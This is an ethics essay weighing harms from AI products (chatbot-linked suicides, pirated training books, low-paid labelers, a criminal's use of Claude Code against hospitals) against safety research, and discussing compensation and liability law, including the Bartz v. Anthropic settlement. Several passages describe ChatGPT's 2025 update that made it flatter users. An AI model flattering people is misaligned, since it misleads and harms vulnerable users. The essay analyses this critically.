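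A product can save lives overall and still leave its users worse off. Suppose the product that kills one person has 900 million users, all equally likely to be the one who dies. It raises each user's risk of death by about 1.1 in a billion, while the lower chance of extinction reduces that risk by 1 in a billion, so users as a group end up slightly worse off. The whole net gain of seven lives goes to people who don't use the product.

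If the company instead lowered the risk of extinction by one in a million, each user would gain about 900 times what they risked, and a well-informed user might gladly accept. This is a good answer to Rawls and Nozick, because the people who bear the risk are then also better off. But it assumes that the risk is spread evenly. If the one death were bound to fall among the roughly 1.2 million people a week who show signs of suicidal planning or intent while using ChatGPT, each of them would face a risk of about 830 in a billion, which is 830 times what they would gain from the original one-in-a-billion effect on extinction.

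Curran, a philosopher at Oxford, describes a donor who faces a similar choice. The donor can pay for a treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients, or can fund AI security research that protects a country of 100 million people. The research would halve the country's one-in-a-million chance of a fatal AI catastrophe, which saves 50 lives in expectation. Someone who adds up lives has to fund the research. Curran argues that anyone who doubts that separate people's claims can be added together should treat the patients, because each patient will almost certainly die without help, while the research lowers each citizen's risk by only one in two million.

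Curran argues that such small risks carry little weight against near-certain death. In Curran's example, a man sees a child choking on the far side of a fairly dangerous road, and he ought to cross despite a tiny chance that a vehicle will kill him. Curran also points out that the catastrophe would kill either everyone in the country or nobody. There is no outcome in which 50 people die, so the donor can't tell the ten patients that 50 others would have died in their place.

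Curran's example is about whom to help. Most people who believe in constraints think it takes more to justify harming someone than to justify not helping them, so the reasoning should apply at least as strongly to a company whose product does the harm. But the reasoning depends on each person's benefit being tiny. If a company could lower everyone's chance of dying by a percentage point, each of eight billion people would have a serious claim, and few philosophers would ignore those claims.

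### Using people "merely as a means"

Immanuel Kant held that we must always treat people as ends in themselves and "never merely as a means". This still allows us to use people in some ways. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means* points out, customers use waiters to get food, and waiters use customers to get tips. It is hard to say what "merely" adds.

The philosopher Onora O'Neill proposes that a person uses someone merely as a means if the other has no chance to refuse. Threats and deception both take that chance away. For example, a customer can't refuse to be tricked into an expensive repair if they don't know about the trick. The state attorneys general claim that OpenAI misled the public about safety. If that is true, users never agreed to the risk they were running, even if they accepted the terms of service.

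Derek Parfit doubted that treating someone merely as a means is always wrong. He imagined a gangster who sees a barista as a mere tool and would treat her in whatever way suited him. But he pays for his coffee and doesn't wrong her by buying it. T. M. Scanlon similarly separates having a bad attitude toward people from acting wrongly toward them.

Like the gangster, an executive who sees users only as revenue may still sell them a safe and useful product. Another who cares deeply about users may carelessly sell a product that kills some of them. A company's expressions of concern are therefore weak evidence that it treats people rightly. Critics also accuse utilitarians of treating people as "mere means", a charge that *The Mere Means Objection* examines. Utilitarians can reply that they count the victim's life exactly as much as anyone else's. Asking how a harm comes about is a better way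 to find out what, if anything, is wrong with it than asking about the attitude behind it.

### What is special about raising money

Harm is a means when it helps someone achieve a goal, as when a pilot bombs civilians to frighten their government into surrendering. Harm is a side effect when the person would achieve the goal just as well without it, as when a pilot bombs a military base and expects some civilians nearby to die.

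Many people think the attack on the base can be justified when the attack on the civilians can't, even if both kill the same number. In the funding argument, the good comes from the money the products earn, and the injuries don't help to earn it. OpenAI gained nothing from Adam Raine's death and would have been better off if he had lived. By this test, nearly every injury that AI products cause is a side effect, which counts in the companies' favor.

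Showing that the harm is a side effect is not enough to excuse the companies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* explains that the good must also be large enough to justify the harm, and that plausible versions of the doctrine require people to minimize the harm. The political theorist Michael Walzer argued that those who cause the harm must be willing to accept extra risk themselves, or give up some of the benefit, to spare the victims. A company that leaves out a known safeguard because it would reduce sales does not meet Walzer's condition.

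The distinction also has a loophole, which the philosopher Jonathan Bennett raised and McMahan (1994) describes in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*. The pilot who bombs civilians could say that he only needs them to look dead until their government surrenders, so their actual deaths are a side effect too.

Warren Quinn tried to close this loophole in *Actions, intentions, and consequences* (1989) by asking whether a person deliberately involves the victim in something that serves the person's own purposes, and whether this involvement leads to the harm. The person doesn't have to want the harm itself. Quinn thought such conduct needs a stronger justification because it presumes that the victim is "available for one's purposes". It is hardest to justify when the person profits from the victim's presence, which Quinn called opportunistic. It is somewhat easier to justify when the victim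 is an obstacle the person wants to remove, and easier still when the person has no use for the victim at all. *The Doctrine of Double Effect and Killing Animals for Food* (Tank and Thiele, 2019) applies this ranking to a whole industry, distinguishing farmers who need the cattle they raise for meat from farmers who have no use for the mice their combine harvesters kill.

Quinn's test can apply to innocent acts. McMahan imagines someone who asks a wealthy uncle to run out in a storm and roll up the car windows. Lightning kills the uncle. The request was innocent, even though it involved him in something that served another person's purposes and led to his death. Quinn answered that the test applies only when the act would already violate someone's rights. McMahan replies that the same request is much worse if the person makes it hoping that lightning will kill the uncle and they will inherit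 his money, although it still violates no right.

A user who gets a dangerously wrong answer from ChatGPT is usually in the position of the innocent nephew's uncle. OpenAI wants the person to use the product but gains nothing from the wrong answer. So the most useful form of Quinn's question for AI companies is whether the company profits from the same thing that hurts the person.

### Four people and four answers

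The first case is a novelist whose book an AI company copied to train a model. The company profits from the book, and would have had less to train on if the novelist had never written it. The copying also harms the novelist, who loses control of the work and may have to compete with a model trained on it. This is opportunistic in Quinn's sense if the copying violates the novelist's rights, as many authors claim and AI companies dispute. There is also some doubt whether using a person's work amounts to using the person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves a similar question open about companies that use information from people's social media.

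A user who becomes dependent on a chatbot is harder to classify, because it depends on what the company was trying to achieve. A lonely person who returned for hours every day would have improved the usage figures behind OpenAI's April 2025 update, which made its chatbot flatter users more. If a company knows this and keeps the feature because it brings people back, it treats lonely people as an opportunity and profits from what hurts them. Advertising makes keeping such a feature more tempting. If the company instead treats dependence as a fault and removes the cause, the harm is much closer to a side effect. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, which counts in its favor.

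The Kenyan workers who labeled disturbing text for OpenAI were harmed by the safety work itself. Unlike the novelist, they agreed to take part. Consent usually makes a large difference, but many philosophers doubt that it always settles the matter. In one example, a poor mother agrees to become a rich man's personal slave if he pays for her children to attend excellent schools. She understands the terms and he doesn't threaten her, yet he still seems to be just using her. The labelers' bargain was far milder, but a worker with few other choices who earns about $2 an hour reading about torture can make the same kind of complaint. These workers also come closest to literally being the price of safety, since their labels were used to build a filter that protected everyone else.

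The answer is different for strangers hit by a cyberattack. When a criminal used Claude Code to attack hospitals and emergency services, Anthropic gained nothing from the victims and would have preferred that he found none. It was the criminal, not Anthropic, who used them for his own purposes. On Quinn's ranking, Anthropic's part in the harm is the easiest of the four to justify. But these victims also have the least reason to accept it, because they never agreed to any risk and may never have used Claude. They can at least demand that a company make a serious effort to keep hackers out when it knows they want its product.

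The strictness of Quinn's test does not depend on how bad the harm is. The test is stricter about copying a novel than about an attack on a hospital, even though only the attack can kill people. A company can use the test to work out how much justification it needs for a given amount of harm, but someone still has to judge how bad the harm is.

### Stealing to give

80,000 Hours rules out stealing or committing fraud in order to give to charity, even when the donation would save many lives. *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job*, which it first published in 2017, estimates that $50,000 given to an effective malaria charity saves about seven lives. At that rate, a thief who stole $1 million and donated it all would save about 140 lives and kill nobody. That is a better result than most AI products could achieve, and the evidence for it is much firmer than the evidence for any estimate about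 extinction.

Sam Bankman-Fried said he was making money to give it away. In 2023, a jury convicted him of defrauding customers of his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX. His companies had invested about $500 million in Anthropic in 2022. It would be hard to argue that Anthropic's safety research, however valuable it turns out to be, made the fraud acceptable.

Selling AI products is usually different from theft, because customers pay willingly and get something useful. Copying books without permission is closer to theft, and so is selling a product with false assurances about its safety. Most of what AI companies do is more like taking a harmful but well-paid job in order to donate the earnings. 80,000 Hours, which has promoted finance jobs for this purpose, advises against careers that directly cause significant harm, even when the good they pay for seems greater than the harm. Its reasons are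 practical as well as moral, since people tend to overestimate the good they will do, and there is often a less harmful job that is almost as good. It urges special caution when the person stands to gain money, influence or status from the harm.

For exceptional cases, 80,000 Hours offers rough thresholds based on its impression of the philosophical literature. Here they are applied to a product that kills 100 people and pays for safety research:

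| How much greater the benefit must be | Lives the research must save | Cut in extinction risk that would do it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times the harm, if the harm is only a side effect | 500 | 1 in 16 million |
| 10 times, for people who mainly weigh consequences | 1,000 | 1 in 8 million |
| 100 times, for many people | 10,000 | 1 in 800,000 |
| 1,000 times, for people who put most weight on moral rules | 100,000 | 1 in 80,000 |

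Someone who believes AI may well kill everyone will think a good safety team could easily achieve any of these reductions. But the thresholds assume that people know how large the benefits and harms are. No AI company can offer that knowledge, and 80,000 Hours advises much more caution without it.

The Petrie-Flom Center (2013) published a related argument about corporate lawyers who donate their earnings. Even if the harm they do is a side effect, the good has to be much greater than the harm, because it doesn't seem right to cause 100 deaths to save 101 people. Some industries may do more harm than their profits could ever repair. A writer quoted on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog, who claimed to have worked on Wall Street for more than three decades, thought that everyone who had packaged mortgages into securities would have to give away more than they had ever made to undo the damage.

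80,000 Hours also lists jobs that probably do too much harm to be worth taking, even for someone who donates, such as developing weapons and doing marketing or research for compulsive habits like smoking and gambling. Designing a chatbot to bring lonely people back as often as possible would fit easily on that list. But 80,000 Hours makes some allowance for high-stakes fields such as national security, where nobody can guarantee they will never do serious harm but some people can prevent a great deal of it. Anthropic's defenders would say frontier AI is such a field.

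### Cars and medicines

A simpler reply is that every useful product hurts someone. Road crashes kill more than a million people a year, yet few people accuse carmakers of sacrificing lives for transport. 80,000 Hours similarly argues that it isn't wrong to become a doctor, even though a doctor is bound to make mistakes and a patient may die as a result.

The comparison with cars and medicines works for an AI product if the people at risk also benefit from it, know roughly what they are risking, and can rely on the maker to have taken reasonable care. An office worker who uses ChatGPT to draft letters is much like a patient who takes a well-tested drug. The comparison doesn't work for a 16-year-old who doesn't know that the safeguards can fail in long conversations, or for a hospital that never bought Claude. Pedestrians also face danger from cars they don't drive, but most of them benefit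 from roads, and elected governments set speed limits and license drivers.

The comparison with medicine also has limits. A regulator approves a drug because it is likely to do patients more good than harm. It would refuse a drug that did its patients more harm than good, even if the profits would pay for promising cancer research. An AI company whose product does more good than harm to the people it affects can defend it without mentioning extinction, but the comparison gives a company no reason to sell a product that fails this test.

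The comparison also weakens when a company can see who is in danger. Curran describes a bystander who can either stop a driverless train, making all its passengers late, or let it run over an unconscious man on the track. The bystander ought to stop the train, however many passengers it carries. Yet most people accept roads, which save a great deal of time but also cause some deaths. One explanation is that each driver accepts a small risk for their own convenience, while the man on the track would die for other people's. A company that sells a chatbot is at first like a road builder. Once its systems detect that a particular user is planning suicide, it is like the bystander, and other users' convenience is no longer a good reason to let the conversation continue as before.

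### The AI ethics critique

AI ethics studies how AI affects people and groups, often through discrimination, surveillance or bad working conditions. Some leading figures in the field think that weighing present victims against a future catastrophe in itself treats those victims as less important.

Timnit Gebru, who lost her job at Google after co-writing a paper on the dangers of large language models, made this case in 2024 with the philosopher Émile Torres. They trace much of the AI safety movement to seven overlapping ideologies, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, which they link to the eugenics movement of the early 20th century. They argue that believers hope superintelligent AI will create a utopia, fear that it will destroy humanity, and treat both as reasons to build it first. Next to those stakes, harm to one group can never look important, because it doesn't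 threaten the whole species.

In their 2025 book *The AI Con*, Emily Bender and Alex Hanna argue that people who promise wonders from AI and people who warn of doom are part of the same hype, since both describe the technology as immensely powerful. They want attention to go instead to the workers and artists whom companies already harm with existing systems.

Some prominent remarks fit the charge. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) quotes Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, who was asked in 2023 about dangers such as biometric surveillance and replied that once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". The same is true of murder, and that is no reason for the police to stop investigating murders while extinction remains a risk. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton was more careful. He called the prospect of machines replacing people "a more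 serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination", which ranks the two problems without dismissing either.

The claim about eugenics is the weakest part of the critique. Even if Gebru and Torres are right about where these ideas came from, the history can't show whether AI is likely to kill everyone. A person also doesn't have to be a longtermist to worry about that risk, since the calculation of eight lives saved counts only people alive today.

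Silva and Oduro have better evidence about whose harm companies have promised to act on. They find that most frontier developers' written safety policies don't require the company to act on racial or other discrimination. The two exceptions they name are NVIDIA and Cohere, which are not among the companies best known for their safety missions. Under a typical policy, a company would have to act if its model could help someone make a biological weapon, but not if the model systematically disadvantaged Black job applicants. Other company rules may cover discrimination, but companies don't present these as their main safety commitments.

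Silva and Oduro also point to people harmed by safety measures themselves. Researchers have found that toxic-language filters, and some training meant to align models, work against certain users, especially speakers of African American English. These researchers presented their work as ethics, not safety.

The media sociologist Nick Couldry takes the danger of extinction seriously. In Jacobin's *The Real AI Misalignment Problem Is Capitalism* (2026), he writes that the fears that led two AI company employees to resign that September "were not hype". He blames both present and future harms on companies developing powerful computing almost entirely for economic ends. He calls the result "predatory" on human life, starting with the human-made work that companies take to train their models. He notes that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, defended letting AI improve itself as the only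 way to stay at the frontier. If Couldry is right, accepting harm now can't make AI safe later, because the same pressure to compete produces both the harm and the danger.

Other writers on the left are divided. Richard Seymour argued in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that insiders who warn of extinction are advertising how important their work is, and that this distracts from damage AI is already doing. Leigh Phillips replied there the next day, in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), that the dangers are real and the left shouldn't ignore them.

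### Do the two concerns compete?

The best direct evidence is about public opinion. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three online survey experiments in which 10,800 participants read news headlines about AI. Headlines about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about current harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, concludes that this counts against a simple version of the distraction theory but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulation. Existential risk could still draw resources away from current harms, because legislatures have limited time and funders have limited money.

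Silva and Oduro's main study shows how the balance of research has changed. They used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten major conferences:

| | AI safety | AI ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in 2020 | 34 | 318 |
| Papers in 2025 | 1,282 | 1,213 |
| Share of all papers in 2025 | 6.4% | 6.0% |
| Papers that mention harm to people, 2020–2025 | 11% | 78% |

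Safety research overtook ethics research in 2025, but the number of ethics papers had almost quadrupled, and their share of all papers had stayed between 5% and 7%. At the general machine learning and language conferences, though, that share fell to 4.2%. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers were mainly about AI control, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk, so research on catastrophic risks can't have directly taken up much space at these conferences. Some of the contrast between the fields comes from Silva and Oduro's narrow definition of safety, under which most work on social bias counts as ethics.

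*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines the distraction argument premise by premise. It argues that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than talk of extinction for the growth in AI hype and investment, because ChatGPT attracted investors and also made people more worried. It adds that companies have recently shown strong concern about immediate harms, because these harms affect their brands.

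Some researchers go further and argue that the two concerns support each other. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) proposes that the damage AI does to society now could make later catastrophes more likely. For example, a country whose citizens no longer trust what they read would find it harder to respond to a pandemic or agree on limits for AI. The paper describes ways this could happen but doesn't estimate how likely they are. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) also calls for the two fields to work together. Its analysis of more than 6,000 papers found that researchers mostly stay within their own field and that few links connect the two.

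Sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear, is an example of a problem for both users and AI safety. Anthropic's researchers studied it in 2023 as a flaw in how developers train models, and in 2025 it harmed people who used ChatGPT. A developer that learns to prevent it protects vulnerable users and gets closer to a model that will tell its developers the truth.

But this answer to the ethics critics weakens the companies' excuse. If fixing a chatbot's flattery is safety work, a company that leaves the flattery in place to pay for safety research is neglecting one kind of safety to fund another. Low pay for labelers and the copying of books are different. Treating labelers and writers better would cost money without teaching anyone how to control a model, so they can't count on safety research to solve their problems. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*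 (2026), which maps the problems that each field studies, finds that work on labor conditions appears much more often in AI ethics than in AI safety.

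## Can later safety gains make up for harm already done?

Safety research can't compensate people a product has already hurt, even if it works and one day protects billions of others. A company that sincerely believes it had to cause some harm therefore has more reason than other companies to compensate its victims. Anthropic has begun paying $1.5 billion to authors and publishers over pirated books, though only after authors sued.

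### How an offset can work

Offsetting means doing something good to cancel out a harm that one causes. The best-studied case is carbon emissions. Someone who takes a flight adds carbon dioxide to the air, and can then pay for trees that remove the same amount.

In *Offsetting and Risk Imposition*, the philosophers Barry and Cullity (2021) argue that whether offsetting a flight's emissions makes the flight acceptable depends on the kind of offset. They illustrate this with a town whose motorboats poison the people downstream, an example from their later reply to a critic, *Do we impose undue risk when we emit and offset?*. Meg goes boating and runs a machine that removes as much poison from the same river as her boat adds, so her trip makes nobody downstream more likely to fall ill. Greg boats on the same river but runs his machine on a different one. He puts the people on the first river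 at greater risk, and it is hard to see how helping people on the second could justify that.

Barry and Cullity think that paying to remove carbon from the air can be like Meg's machine. Delay matters little, because carbon stays in the air for so long. They start from an estimate that one person's lifetime emissions, if they remain in the air for 1,000 years, shorten other people's lives by about six months in total. If each year's offset takes effect one year late, the harm falls to about a thousandth of that, or roughly four hours.

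John, Askell and Wilkinson argue in *The moral inefficacy of carbon offsetting* that people who offset their emissions can still act wrongly. Weather is chaotic, so adding carbon in one place and removing it in another changes where storms strike, and different people die. Barry and Cullity compare this to shaking a bag of lottery balls just before the draw, which probably changes who loses but gives nobody worse odds. John and colleagues reply that keeping everyone's odds the same is not enough to justify the act. They imagine a mercenary who fires into a crowd of civilians and then throws in a bulletproof vest, which returns each person's risk to what it was before. They think the mercenary still acts wrongly.

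Extinction threatens an AI company's customers along with everyone else, so the company might compare itself to Meg. The comparison is weaker for users in a mental health crisis, who bear far more of a chatbot's danger than other customers do. Meg's defense also applies only to risks, before anyone is hurt, because later research can't improve the chances of someone who has already died.

### What kind of offset is safety research?

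John and colleagues distinguish four kinds of offset, using a man named Hiroki who drops a brick over Gemma's foot. The last column applies each kind to a chatbot that endangers a user:

| Kind of offset | What Hiroki does | What an AI company might do |
|---|---|---|
| Prevents the harm | Catches the brick | Steps in before the user is hurt |
| Compensates the victim | Pays Gemma's hospital bills | Pays the user or the family |
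| Protects others from similar harm | Gives to a charity that protects bricklayers' feet | Fixes the fault for later users |
| Protects others from different harm | Gives to UNICEF | Pays for research on preventing extinction |

John and colleagues conclude that on most moral theories, only preventing the harm makes the original act permissible. Compensation leaves the act wrong, though failing to compensate may be a further wrong. Research on extinction belongs in the last row, and they know of nothing commonly called an offset that belongs there. Research on sycophancy fits the third row better, but it still doesn't help people flattery has already hurt. Amanda Askell, who co-wrote the paper, is also the lead author of the constitution in which Anthropic defends its "calculated bet".

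The companies could reply that they are not offsetting. In *Moral Offsetting*, Foerster counts a good act as an offset only if the person could have done it without the harm. On this view, stepping on someone's foot is part of the rescue if it is the only way to reach five people in danger. John and colleagues would similarly say that a person who can afford a donation only because of a polluting business trip is choosing the lesser evil.

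This reply works only if the harmful product passes the necessity test. If it doesn't, the company could have done the research without harming the victims, so the research doesn't excuse the harm.

Foerster also considers a rule that only good deeds beyond what duty requires can offset a wrong. For example, nobody can make up for a wrong by refraining from murder. Under this rule, a company couldn't count the pre-release tests it owes its customers. Research it gives away to rivals would be a better candidate.

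Foerster thinks a good deed can sometimes cancel the blame for a bad one, even when the bad deed remains wrong, provided the person acts at least partly for the right reasons. An AI company could therefore deserve more praise than blame overall and still owe something to the people it hurt.

### A debt to particular people

Corrective justice requires wrongdoers to repair the losses of the people they wronged. If you crash into a neighbor's car and donate the cost of the repair to a hospital, the donation may do more good than the repair would have, but your neighbor still has a broken car and a claim against you. In private law, which covers disputes like this one, each person's claims and duties are likewise justified by the relationship between the two parties (Steel, 2025).

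The OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion pledge is a gift to humanity at large. It may do enormous good, but it doesn't reduce what OpenAI owes a family if a court finds that ChatGPT contributed to a relative's death.

Some philosophers think greater needs can outweigh this kind of debt. In *Offsetting Risks to the Unjustly Advantaged* (2016), Brian Berkey considers someone who wrongly puts well-off neighbors at risk and has limited money to make amends. Berkey accepts that the neighbors have a special claim, but thinks it can be weaker than the claims of people threatened by malaria, because the neighbors remain unjustly advantaged even after the wrong.

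The argument is reasonable when the people harmed had an unjust advantage, but that applies to few of the people AI products have hurt. It doesn't apply to the Kenyan workers who labeled text for OpenAI or to teenagers in crisis. Anthropic and OpenAI also have enough money to both compensate people and pay for safety research.

### The hiker and the cabin

*Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life* (Feinberg, 1977) describes a backpacker caught in a sudden blizzard in the mountains. The backpacker breaks a window to get into a locked cabin, then eats the owner's food and burns the furniture to keep warm until the storm passes three days later. Almost everyone agrees that this was justified, even though the cabin belonged to someone else.

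Feinberg borrows a distinction from the philosopher Judith Thomson. To *infringe* a right is to do what the right forbids, and to *violate* it is to do so wrongly. The hiker infringes the owner's rights without violating them. Many people think the hiker still has to pay for the window, the food and the furniture. Chapman writes in *NOMOS XXXIII* that the break-in upsets a moral balance that only compensation can restore.

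Not everyone accepts the duty to pay. A contributor to the ODG archive, a legal mailing list, explains that under American law the hiker would have to pay for the food and firewood. As the contributor understands British law, the hiker would owe nothing, having done nothing wrong. The contributor prefers the British rule and would like to live in a society where people take in those in distress without expecting payment. That rule is attractive among neighbors who might each need shelter one day, but much less so when a company worth about $1 trillion asks a bereaved family to forgo compensation.

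AI companies differ from the hiker in ways that mostly strengthen the case for paying. The storm surprised the hiker, while the companies chose to enter a race they had described as dangerous. The hiker also took things that money can replace. A company can't make up for a death by paying, but it can cover the family's costs and acknowledge that it owed them something.

Even if a company, unlike the hiker, acts for everyone's benefit, that is no reason to leave the people it harms with the whole cost. Governments pay landowners when they take land for a public road, even though the whole public benefits. That benefit may be a reason for taxpayers to share the cost, but it doesn't justify leaving all of it with the landowner.

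A company that sincerely believes it must sell an imperfect product for humanity's sake is in effect claiming to be in the hiker's position, so it should expect to pay even for injuries it considers justified. It could still contest cases in which it honestly doubts that it caused the injury, as OpenAI does over Adam Raine's death. But it would have little reason to ask lawmakers to limit its liability for harm it did cause, or to make victims prove it was careless.

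### Bartz v. Anthropic

The largest payment by either company to people who say it wronged them is over books. According to *Order on Fair Use*, the June 2025 ruling in *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*, Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 books, in early 2021, knowing it was pirated. In June 2021 he downloaded at least five million more copies from Library Genesis, a pirate library. In 2022 Anthropic took copies from another pirate library, the Pirate Library Mirror. The ruling puts the total at more than seven million copies. Anthropic later became "not so gung ho" about training on them for legal reasons, but kept the copies.

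Judge William Alsup found that Anthropic could have bought books from many places but "preferred to steal them" to avoid what Amodei had called a "legal/practice/business slog". So Anthropic can't use the hiker's defense here, because it had a lawful, if slower, way to get the books.

The novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic in 2024. Judge Alsup ruled that training a model on copyrighted books was fair use, which does not require permission, but that the claims over pirated copies could go to trial (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Right to Use Copyrighted Books to Train AI Models* (2025)). Anthropic later bought copies of some of the books it had pirated, but Alsup wrote that this "will not absolve it of liability for the theft", as quoted in PPC Land's *Court finds fair use in AI training but rejects piracy defense*. This is close to a legal version of the argument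 that later good does not cancel earlier harm.

#### The settlement

The two sides agreed in August 2025, before any trial, to settle for $1.5 billion. Alsup gave preliminary approval that September and has since retired. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín of the US District Court for the Northern District of California gave final approval on July 20, 2026, in the *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026).

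The settlement covers 482,460 works, at about $3,000 each. The usual legal minimum is $750 per work, which would have come to about $362 million. If a jury had found that Anthropic broke the law willfully and awarded the maximum of $150,000, the bill would have been

482,460 × $150,000 = $72,369,000,000,

or more than five times the $13 billion that Anthropic raised from investors in September 2025. Anthropic had a strong reason to settle whatever it thought it owed. The authors also faced the risk of losing at trial or waiting through years of appeals.

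Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) calculates that about $3,127 remains for each claimed work after legal fees and other costs. Many authors will have to split that equally with a publisher that still holds rights to the book. The publisher Bloomsbury has 14,087 titles on the list, so its half would come to about $21 million.

Anthropic must also destroy the pirated files. It told the court that it had not trained any of its commercially released models on the LibGen or PiLiMi collections, but ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) describes the payments as compensation for training Claude on pirated copies. The legal claim that survived Alsup's ruling was about how Anthropic got and kept the books. Authors can still sue over what Claude writes and over anything Anthropic has done since August 25, 2025.

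#### Who was left out, and where the case stands

The list has far fewer works than the seven million copies, partly because the pirate libraries held duplicates. It also leaves out books that nobody registered with the US Copyright Office in time. Some authors lost their share because a publisher had failed to register their books.

Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026) notes that the most substantial objections came from people outside the settlement. The court declined to consider those objections but said these people could still bring their own claims. That right is worth little to many of them because US law generally denies the fixed damages of $750 or more to authors who didn't register in time. Rights holders who opted out of the settlement are in a better position, and about 100 authors and publishers have sued Anthropic separately.

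The first payments from Anthropic's copyright settlement went out in the week of November 23, 2026. They came to $2,203.56 per work for nearly 450,000 works (Faisal, *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins*, 2026). According to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement Website, this is about 70% of what each work is due, and the rest will follow Anthropic's final payment into the fund. Two groups of lawyers have appealed over fees, and a class member has appealed over the amounts and the exclusion of unregistered books. In October, a textbook authors' association told the judge that the process for settling disputes over shares was confusing and favored publishers (PayAuthors, *Textbook and Academic Authors Association tells the Bartz judge*, 2026).

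The settlement is corrective justice for the authors it covers, since the money goes to people whose books Anthropic took. But Anthropic agreed to it under the threat of a ruinous verdict, more than four years after the first downloads, so it is weak evidence that the company is willing to pay. It is better evidence that Anthropic can afford to pay, because the whole $1.5 billion equals about eight days of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

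### What the companies want from liability law

Anthropic and OpenAI have taken different positions on bills that would change when AI companies have to pay for harm. OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, while Anthropic asked lawmakers to change the bill so that it relied less on enforcing safety rules before any harm occurred and more on holding companies liable after a catastrophe.

The companies split again over SB 3444, an Illinois bill that OpenAI supported and Anthropic opposed, Wired reported in April 2026. The bill would have protected developers from liability when their models contributed to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or to at least $1 billion in property damage. To qualify, a developer would have had to publish safety reports and not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic argued that transparency rules should not release companies from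 liability.

Two bills in Congress would change AI developers' liability in opposite ways. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue their developers. That would override OpenAI's position that ChatGPT is a service. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from June 2025, would protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their tools, if the developers publish technical details.

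Anthropic's record on liability is more consistent with a sincere safety argument than OpenAI's. OpenAI's support for the Illinois bill is hard to reconcile with its mission, because the bill covered the disasters the company says it exists to prevent. But holding companies liable for catastrophes does little for people hurt in ordinary use, and it can't deter a company from causing a disaster that would leave nobody to sue.

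### Would a fund serve victims better?

A serious argument against making AI companies pay for every injury in court is that it could push customers toward more dangerous products. Suppose a careful company's chatbot injures five people per million customers, a careless rival's injures ten, and each injury costs $1 million in damages. The careful company pays $5 per customer and the rival pays $10, so liability gives companies a reason to be careful. But if the rival gives its model away from a country where American courts can't reach it, the careful company still pays $5 per customer and the rival pays nothing.

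Lawsuits are also a slow and uneven way to help people. Rosenberg, a law professor writing about products and chemicals that expose many people to harm, argues that people choosing in advance would want their claims handled together. The Bartz settlement supports this. Rights holders claimed 91% of the works, and most of those authors could never have afforded to sue Anthropic alone.

American vaccine policy offers a model for compensating people harmed by a product. In the 1980s, lawsuits drove several manufacturers out of the market, and Congress, fearing shortages, created a compensation program in 1986. The program is now funded by a tax on each dose of 75 cents per disease the vaccine prevents. People with certain injuries can get money without proving that anyone was careless. The program has paid out more than $5 billion, but it has capped payments for pain and suffering at $250,000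 since 1986.

A similar levy on chatbots, at $1 a year for each of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users, would raise $900 million from OpenAI, or about 7% of its 2025 revenue. That would pay $1 million each to 900 people or their families. Deciding who qualifies would be hard, because many people who die by suicide would have done so without a chatbot. But chat records would often give the fund better evidence than a vaccine program has.

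A fund can also satisfy corrective justice. John and colleagues describe the philosopher Victor Tadros's argument that two wrongdoers may swap debts if each can more easily compensate the other's victim, because both victims still get what they are owed. A shared fund does this for many wrongdoers and victims, whereas safety research doesn't compensate the victims.

The main danger of a flat levy is that a careless company would pay no more than a careful one. Insurers could solve this by charging riskier companies more. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes requiring developers of dangerous systems to carry liability insurance. He would also let courts add punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that a company risked a catastrophe too large to insure.

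A company could compensate people it has harmed without waiting for Congress to act. Within two months of its 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, BP agreed, under pressure from the White House, to put $20 billion into a compensation fund. The fund was paying claims years before a court ruled on BP's share of the blame.

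## Can a company be trusted to judge this argument in its own case?

A company cannot be trusted to judge this argument in its own case on its word alone. The people at Anthropic and OpenAI who decide whether a product's harm is worth accepting gain money and influence by deciding that it is. Both companies have dropped promises that would have limited their growth. Both also held back some work for safety in 2026, but only for weeks at a time, and each kept control over when to resume.

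### An argument with no stopping point

A judge who owns shares in a company shouldn't hear a case about it, however honest the judge is. But AI companies routinely judge their own cases. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes reports, written by its own employees, on whether it believes the benefits of the models it sells justify the risks.

Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which weakens their financial interest but doesn't remove it. A founder with a $10 billion stake would still keep $2 billion and would choose where the other $8 billion went. Founders may also want influence or to have been right, and a pledge to donate money doesn't reduce either motive.

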